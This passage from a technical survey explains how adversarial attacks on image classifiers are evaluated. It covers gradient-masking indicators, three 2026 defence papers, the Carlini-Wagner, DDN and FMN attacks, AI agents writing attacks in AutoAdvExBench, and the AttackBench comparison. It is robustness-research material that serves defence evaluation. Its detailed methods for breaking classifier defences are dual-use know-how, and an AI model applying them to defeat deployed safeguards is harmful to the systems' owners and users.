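| k-winners-take-all | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 2, 3, 4 | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 4, 6 | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Local-change detector | 4, 6 | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
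| JPEG compression | 1, 5 | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 4, 6 | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Some of the attacks were simple to repair. Defensive distillation saturates the network's output, so Pintor and colleagues attacked the scores before the final layer. The diverse ensemble, which combines several networks trained to differ, had been tested with only ten steps of PGD, and 100 steps reduced its accuracy to zero. For k-winners-take-all, they averaged the loss over 2,000 randomly altered copies of each image. Indicators 4 and 6 still triggered afterwards, so even 9% may overstate the model's robustness.

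Auto-PGD's adaptive step size could not replace these repairs. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD failed completely against defensive distillation. With DLR loss, it failed on most images against the local-change detector, which flags images where small changes alter the network's decision in an unusual way. DLR also did badly against deep neural rejection, which adds a class for suspicious inputs. That defence uses RBF machines, whose scores are all nearly equal far from the training data, so DLR's denominator is almost zero there.

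The indicators did not trigger for an undefended network, for an adversarially trained one that kept 48% accuracy, or for SecML's line-search solver on the linear Drebin detector. For MalConv, a neural network that classifies Windows programs from their raw bytes, they flagged the final sigmoid and silent successes on 12% of the samples. The measured robust accuracy of 26% was therefore too high.

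Indicator 6 is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues checked ten images for each of six other defended image models, and the indicator triggered on two to ten of them per model. They call all six evaluations unreliable, but they did not report a stronger attack on these models. A solver that fails without a budget may be stuck far from the original image, so its failure doesn't show how many successful changes it missed within the budget.

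### Gradient stability in a 2026 study

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, August 2026) examined whether the path of a PGD run reveals how robust a model is. It used small networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. One was trained normally, and two were trained on PGD attacks with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

| Training | Accuracy at budget 0.1 | Accuracy at budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
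| Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| On attacks with budget 0.1 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| On attacks with budget 0.2 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The two adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves, with final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably show robustness, because the networks' accuracies at budget 0.2 differ by 60 percentage points. But the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar curves are to be expected.

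Durgule found that the number of steps before the first wrong label separated the models more clearly. This measure is closely related to robust accuracy, since an image that the model labels correctly at every step counts as robust in that run.

The study measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 when both point the same way. At the first step, it averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the more robust network trained at 0.2. Unstable gradient directions alone therefore do not show that a defence is masking its weaknesses.

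### Robustness from reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026), Zou, Zhao and colleagues trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network picks a label, partly at random, and receives a reward if the label is correct. On CIFAR-10, PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 7 left this network with 55.77% accuracy, compared with 5.00% for the same network with ordinary training.

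The other tests show that most of this difference comes from masking. When Zou and colleagues tested the new network on adversarial images made by attacking the ordinary one, the new network's accuracy was only 8.29%. Raising the ℓ2 budget from 0.5 to 7 lowered its accuracy under direct PGD only from 71.17% to 55.77%.

Their ℓ∞ results give a tighter bound. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a change within an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most

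(16/255) × √3072 ≈ 3.48.

Every change within the ℓ∞ budget is also within an ℓ2 budget of 3.5. PGD reduced accuracy to 4.18% with the ℓ∞ budget, so true robust accuracy is at most 4.18% at an ℓ2 budget of 3.5, and it cannot be higher at 7. With the larger ℓ2 budget, however, PGD reduced accuracy only to 65.52%, so it must have missed successful changes for at least 61% of the images.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their training method makes successful changes harder to find but doesn't remove them. They still see a practical benefit, because an attacker would need more than standard PGD. But the extra work is small, since an attacker with the training data can train an ordinary surrogate in about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, while the defender needs about 300 minutes.

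AutoAttack reduced the network trained with both reinforcement learning and adversarial training to 32.41% accuracy, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone. Zou and colleagues give the budget as 7.0 without naming the norm. The results are close to those of their ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, so the budget was probably 7/255. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the combined network's advantage shrank to about one percentage point.

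The combined network also shows signs of masking. Direct PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 7 left it with 48.63% accuracy, but changes computed on another network left it with 22.56%. An attack designed for this training method might also bring accuracy below the AutoAttack result, but Zou and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

### Robustness from oscillating neurons

The September 2026 paper *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* describes a network whose neurons behave like coupled oscillators, each influencing its neighbours. Before learning the labels, it learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. On CIFAR-10, the network kept 76.63% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 without adversarial training.

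The oscillators start in random states, so the test used AutoAttack's version for random models, averaging each gradient over 20 draws. This version runs two forms of Auto-PGD and omits the targeted attack, FAB and Square Attack. A separate run of Square Attack left 81.81% accuracy. Square Attack uses no gradients and should be weaker than an attack with useful ones, so this result gives no sign of gradient masking. Accuracy under ordinary PGD also fell as expected, from 79.80% after 10 steps to 76.10% after 100.

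The transfer test gives a warning sign. Changes computed on a standard network, with no knowledge of the defence, reduced accuracy to 70.59%, about six points lower than under the attack with full knowledge. The paper accepts that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further.

This also weakens the claim that the method beats the best earlier random defence, which had 71.29% accuracy. Transfer attacks already reduce the new network's accuracy below that figure, although they might lower the older defence's accuracy too.

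The next table compares the checks in the three 2026 papers. Percentages are robust accuracies, and a dash means the paper reports no such test. The first column covers the network trained at a budget of 0.1.

| Check | Trajectory study | Reinforcement learning | Oscillating neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough steps | Loss levelled off within 20 steps | – | 79.80% after 10 steps, 76.10% after 100 |
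| Restarts of PGD | 3 | – | 5 |
| Larger budget | 72.98% at 0.1, 8.35% at 0.2 | 71.17% at 0.5, 55.77% at 7 | – |
| Changes from another model | – | 8.29% | 70.59% |
| Attack without gradients | – | 11.96%, as part of AutoAttack | 81.81% |
| Attack with no budget | – | – | – |

An attack with no limit on perturbation size would be a useful next test of the oscillating network. Increasing the dimension of each oscillator from 2 to 4 raised ordinary accuracy to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. The change may have removed real robustness, or it may have made the gradients usable again. A version without random starting states kept 76.81% robust accuracy under the same evaluation. Without that randomness, the full standard AutoAttack could test it directly.

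### Can AI agents write the attacks?

The remedies for Indicators 5 and 6 still depend on someone understanding the defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work. It has 51 implementations of published image-classifier defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to write an attack that changes the images within a fixed budget. The agent succeeds if accuracy falls below half its original value.

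Existing general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that attacks in four stages without human help. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its language model, it broke 11 of the 51 published defences and 13 of the 24 exercises. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke only six published defences but 18 exercises.

The table shows how many of the 51 published defences the agent got through each stage with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

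| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful single-step attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a multi-step attack | 11 |

Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Gradient masking also stopped them. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient that added up the pixel values. When obfuscated gradients made the multi-step attack fail, the agent never found the right fix.

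These results date from March 2025. AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so the success rates do not show what current agents can do.

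## A hundred attack implementations under one query budget: AttackBench

The checks in the last section help an evaluator find out why an attack failed, but not which attack to run. Published comparisons are little help, because developers usually show their new attack beating earlier ones on networks and settings they chose themselves. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared 102 implementations of about 20 attacks under the same query limit. Many of the strongest were minimum-distance attacks.

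### Carlini–Wagner: a penalty weight for each image

The attack by Carlini and Wagner replaces the requirement that the label be wrong with a penalty. For an ℓ2 distance, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(J(x + δ), 0),

where the weight c sets how much a correct label counts against a small change. Take a single feature with J = 2 − δ. With c = 2, the minimum is at δ = 1, where J is still 1 and the attack has failed. Any c of 4 or more gives δ = 2, which is exactly on the boundary. A binary search between 0 and 10 would try 5, 2.5 and 3.75, and so close in on 4.

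A larger c does no harm in this example. But on a neural network, it makes the first steps lower J with almost no weight on the distance, and the search can end in a poor local minimum. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. In 70% of their test cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the distance obtained with the best c.

To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimises w, which can take any value. Clipping pixels inside the objective is simpler, but the gradient is then zero for any pixel that overshoots its limit, so gradient descent cannot bring it back.

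The method's drawback is that it needs many gradients. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of the penalty, they used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 steps in each. The search is hard to shorten because the best weight varies widely. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found best weights from about 0.0005 to 32 on handwritten digits.

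### DDN: a radius that shrinks and grows

Rony and colleagues' own attack, DDN, has no penalty weight. It keeps a radius ε, which starts at 1, and repeats three steps:

1. Move from the current point along the gradient of the cross-entropy, scaled to a step length α.
2. Shrink the radius by 5% if the current point already fools the model. Otherwise, increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the whole perturbation to the new radius and clip the result to the box.

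The step length falls from 1 to 0.01 on a cosine schedule. The attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it has visited.

As an example, take the detector from the line-search section with a higher constant:

g(x) = (x1 − 1)² + 0.5(x2 − 1.5)² − 0.4.

The input starts at (0, 0), where g is 1.725, and the attack succeeds when g is negative. With two classes, raising the cross-entropy lowers g. The step length stays very close to 1 for the first four iterations of a 100-iteration run, so the table uses 1.

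| Iteration | Current point | Radius | New point | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails | 1.050 | (0.840, 0.630) | 0.004 |
| 2 | Fails | 1.103 | (0.665, 0.880) | −0.095 |
| 3 | Succeeds | 1.047 | (0.700, 0.780) | −0.050 |
| 4 | Succeeds | 0.995 | (0.651, 0.752) | 0.001 |

In the second iteration, the downhill direction at (0.840, 0.630) is (0.345, 0.939). A step of length 1 leads to (1.185, 1.569), and rescaling this to a radius of 1.103 gives (0.665, 0.880). The attack failed at a radius of 1.050 but later succeeded at 1.047 because the direction had improved.

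The smallest successful change here has length 0.996, so the best result after four iterations is about 5% too long. After that, the iterations alternate between success and failure, and each pair multiplies the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. DDN needs roughly 40 more iterations to get close to 0.996.

The next table compares the two attacks on undefended networks. Distances are ℓ2 averages over successful attacks.

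| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner, gradients | Carlini–Wagner, distance | DDN, 100 gradients | DDN, 1,000 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54,007 | 1.396 | 1.456 | 1.424 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36,009 | 0.154 | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet | 21,309 | 0.469 | 0.383 | 0.362 |

Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took more than 35 hours with Carlini–Wagner and less than 10 minutes with 100 iterations of DDN, which failed on 0.4% of the images. On MNIST, however, Carlini–Wagner found slightly smaller changes than DDN.

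### FMN: estimating the radius from the gradient

DDN works only for ℓ2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) develops it into the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which also handles ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. DDN rescales every perturbation to exactly the current radius, which makes exploration hard under the sparse norms, whereas FMN projects a perturbation only if it lies outside that radius. FMN also follows the gradient of J instead of that of the cross-entropy.

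Until its first success, FMN sets the radius with a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary:

ε = ‖δ‖_p + J(x + δ) / ‖∇J(x + δ)‖_q,

where q is the dual norm. For a linear detector this is exact. In the DDN example, the first estimate is 1.725/2.5 = 0.69. The resulting point fails, and the next two estimates are 0.97 and 1.00. The third point succeeds at a length of 0.999, already within 0.4% of the minimum. After that, FMN shrinks the radius after a success and increases it after a failure, as DDN does, but by a percentage that itself falls towards zero.

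This quick convergence depends on a smooth objective. Pintor and colleagues found that FMN clearly beat its rivals under ℓ1 but only matched them under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, especially on defended networks, which they suspect have noisy gradients and flat regions. A minimum-distance attack can also compete at a fixed perturbation budget. Against an undefended ImageNet network, FMN fooled 55.2% of images at a small ℓ∞ budget, compared with 51.0% for PGD with the same number of queries.

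### Budget search for fixed-budget attacks

Cinà and colleagues use budget search to compare PGD and Auto-PGD with the attacks above. They call it a line search, but it varies the size of the allowed region rather than the step length.

The search starts with a perturbation budget of 100 for ℓ0, 10 for ℓ1, 1 for ℓ2 and 1/255 for ℓ∞. It runs the attack ten times, halving the budget after a success and doubling it after a failure until there has been one of each, then bisecting the interval between them. If the smallest ℓ2 change the attack can find is 0.3, the search tries 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, and its best result after ten runs is 0.301.

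These runs share 2,000 queries, which leaves about 100 iterations for each, while a minimum-distance attack can use 1,000 iterations in a single run. If a short run fails at a budget where a longer one would have succeeded, the budget search also wrongly moves to larger budgets.

### How the benchmark works

AttackBench covers implementations from six libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, ART, TorchAttacks and DeepRobust) and the original code of many attacks. It uses all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 images from ImageNet. It also uses nine networks, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Of the CIFAR-10 networks, one is undefended, two are adversarially trained, one has a certified defence and one uses k-winners-take-all. Of the ImageNet networks, one is undefended and three are adversarially trained.

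Cinà and colleagues report 815 runs, but they describe testing 102 implementations on each of five networks and 35 on each of the other four, which adds up to 650. They left out many of the weaker implementations on ImageNet to save computation.

Each attack runs unmodified with its default settings, except Carlini–Wagner, whose usual 10,000 steps per round would exceed the query budget. Any wrong label counts as a success. A wrapper around the network counts forward and backward passes. After 2,000 of them, it returns only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can finish without crashing but gets no further information. The wrapper also records the smallest successful change during the run, so a success counts even if the attack doesn't report it.

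### The optimality score

For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest change that any attack in the pool found. Together these distances give the lowest robust-accuracy curve the pool can produce. An attack's score depends on how far its own curve lies above this one:

score = (A_none − A_attack) / (A_none − A_best).

Each A is the area under a curve from a budget of zero to the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. A_none is the area for an attack that never succeeds.

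Suppose the smallest changes found for five inputs are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, as in the first section. The attack under test finds 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 1.2. Up to a budget of 0.9, the area under the best curve is 0.38 and the area under the attack's curve is 0.40. An attack that never succeeds leaves accuracy at 80%, which gives an area of 0.72. The score is

(0.72 − 0.40) / (0.72 − 0.38) ≈ 94%.

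The error on the last input does not lower the score, because the area ends at 0.9. That end point depends only on the hardest image, so a single image can distort the score. If both attacks needed a change of 9 on the last input, the score would rise to 99.6%, even though the error on the third input would be the same. Scores from different networks are therefore hard to compare.

A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the pool found a smaller change. Every attack may have missed a still smaller one. Exact solvers could measure how far the best result is from the true minimum, but not on networks of this size. Adding a stronger attack to the pool can also lower the scores of all the others.

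This matters most under ℓ0, where there are only six implementations of five attacks. The pool lacks Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD, which came closest to σ-zero in earlier tests.

### Leaders under each norm

The table gives the average scores of the leading attacks in per cent. PDPGD is a minimum-distance attack that adjusts its penalty weight during the run instead of repeating the run for each weight.

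| Norm | First on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | First on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 | σ-zero, 99.8 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | ℓ1-Auto-PGD, 90.9 | Auto-PGD, 98.0 |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9 | Auto-PGD, 92.9 | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6 | Auto-PGD, 97.5 | Targeted Auto-PGD, 99.2 |

Only σ-zero had a clear lead. Auto-PGD did surprisingly well given that it had to divide its queries among ten budgets, but it was slower. On CIFAR-10, the original ℓ1-Auto-PGD took 892 seconds, compared with 280 for PDPGD.

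The averages hide large differences between networks. FAB, from AutoAttack, scored about 97 under ℓ2 on the undefended CIFAR-10 network and about 1 on the k-winners-take-all network. DDN scored 98 and 83 on the same two networks. ALMA, another minimum-distance attack, scored about 99 and 98 on two networks, ranking first or second on each, but scored 38 on k-winners-take-all. An evaluator who picks an attack by its average score may get a poor result on an unusual defence.

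Several developers of the benchmark also worked on σ-zero, DDN or FMN, but their code and results are public, so others can repeat the comparison. A more serious concern is that, as in the σ-zero study, none of the networks were trained against ℓ0 attacks, and this may favour gradient attacks.

### When the same attack gets different scores

Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9 in its original version and about 26 in ART. On one adversarially trained network, the scores were 97 and 3. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to restarts, because ART starts the attack five times by default and the original starts it once. If each start takes 100 iterations, an unsuccessful run in ART uses 1,000 queries, so two failures exhaust the budget before the search reaches small perturbations.

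ART's low score comes from a default setting that suits a single fixed budget rather than a search over ten budgets, so it doesn't mean that the code is wrong. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the five starts might have helped.

On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2 under ℓ2 and 39.1 under ℓ∞, compared with 95.9 and 97.0 for the AdvLib version. Cinà and colleagues point to the loss as the notable difference, since the original used cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used the difference-of-logits ratio, but they do not report a run in which only the loss changed. On CIFAR-10, the two versions scored within about two points of each other under both norms. The loss may explain most of the ImageNet gap, but other differences in the code could contribute.

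Some failures came from programming errors. TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward pass on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, and succeeded on 5.2% of images, presumably the ones the network already misclassified. It worked when given one image at a time, and scored as well as the best ℓ∞ attacks. Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN can crash during projection, and the original version of the Brendel and Bethge attack crashes if the network classifies any starting point correctly.

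The TorchAttacks implementation changed no labels and should have scored zero, but the detailed results give it 66. Such cases don't affect the ranking of the leading attacks, which succeeded on nearly every image, but they make the lower part of the table less trustworthy.

In a shorter account of the benchmark, Cinà and colleagues warn that a developer who relies on a faulty implementation may deploy a vulnerable model with a false sense of security. The choice of implementation can also greatly affect the results in a defence paper. An evaluator who used ART's Auto-PGD with 2,000 queries would have found much larger ℓ1 distances than one who used the original implementation on the same model.

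### Evidence on step rules, line search and restarts

Cinà and colleagues observe that no top-ranked attack used a fixed step size. Most shortened their steps on a cosine schedule or when progress slowed. However, the basic iterative method (BIM), an early form of PGD with signed steps of fixed length, scored almost as high under ℓ∞. It scored 94.6 on CIFAR-10, three points behind the leader, and 98.0 on ImageNet, one point behind the leader and one point ahead of AdvLib's ordinary Auto-PGD. A schedule therefore seems to help dense attacks only modestly, which agrees with Croce and Hein's results.

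Nearly all the leading attacks also normalise the gradient or use only its signs. The benchmark does not run any attack both with and without normalisation, so it shows only that successful attacks share this feature. The earlier test of σ-zero without its scaling is better evidence that normalisation helps. Fewer of the leading attacks use momentum or Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each feature.

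The benchmark provides little evidence on line search because it did not include SecML's solvers. The closest attack it tested is ART's version of Carlini–Wagner, which repeatedly halves or doubles its step along the gradient (*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, 2018). This version's ℓ2 scores average 69 over the five CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 78 to 82 for the versions in Foolbox, CleverHans and AdvLib, and 65 for the one in TorchAttacks.

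This is weak evidence against line search. About three-quarters of the ART version's queries were backward passes, whereas a line search mainly adds forward passes. Cinà and colleagues note that some implementations of the attack differentiate two class scores separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one. The extra backward passes alone could account for the lower score.

Restarts hurt ART's Auto-PGD because the query budget was tight and every start optimized the same objective. Targeted Auto-PGD also runs several times, but it targets a different wrong class each time, and it ranked first under ℓ∞ on both datasets. These results fit the earlier finding that one run per wrong class usually works better than many random starts.

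Default settings limit all these comparisons. When Pintor and colleagues tuned the settings for each image, FMN and the Brendel and Bethge attack both had a median ℓ0 distance of 8 on one defended CIFAR-10 network. With the same settings for all images, the median was 11 for FMN and 28 for the Brendel and Bethge attack. A ranking based on defaults therefore favors attacks that need little tuning. It is useful to someone who will not tune the attacks, but it is not a fair comparison of the underlying algorithms. *HO-FMN* (2024) searches automatically for better FMN settings.

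The results also cover only images. A benchmark with binary features or constraints between columns might rank the solvers differently, since rounding and repair can make a successful continuous attack fail. Counting queries also introduces a bias, because a forward and a backward pass count equally even if one takes longer.

### From single attacks to ensembles

In the conference version, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025) recommend testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones and promise a continuously updated leaderboard. In August 2025, the AttackBench website still listed the same 102 implementations and nine models.

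The main development since then is the July 2026 study by Scionis and colleagues, some of whom also built AttackBench. They rename the optimality score the Attack Optimality Index, but object to ranking attacks individually, because an attack with a low average score may succeed on the images where the top-ranked attack fails. Giving every attack the same query budget also wastes queries, because some attacks stop improving after 100 or 200.

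The method builds an ensemble greedily. At each step, it gives more queries to the attack that raises the ensemble's average score most per added query. If 1,000 queries for one attack would raise the score by 4 points and 200 for another would raise it by 2, the second attack gets its queries first, because it gains 0.01 points per query instead of 0.004.

Scionis and colleagues tested the resulting ensembles on 13 defended networks not used to build them. Under ℓ2, the ensemble with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack's score on 12 networks, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries at its standard budget. Under ℓ1, the ensemble did so on eight networks with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. Under ℓ∞, where AutoAttack is strongest, the best result was 10 of 13.

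These scores cover the whole curve, while AutoAttack is designed for one budget at a time, so the comparison favours the minimum-distance ensembles. The reference curve again comes from a pool of known attacks. A larger allowance brings the ensemble closer to that curve, but we don't know how far the curve lies above the true one.
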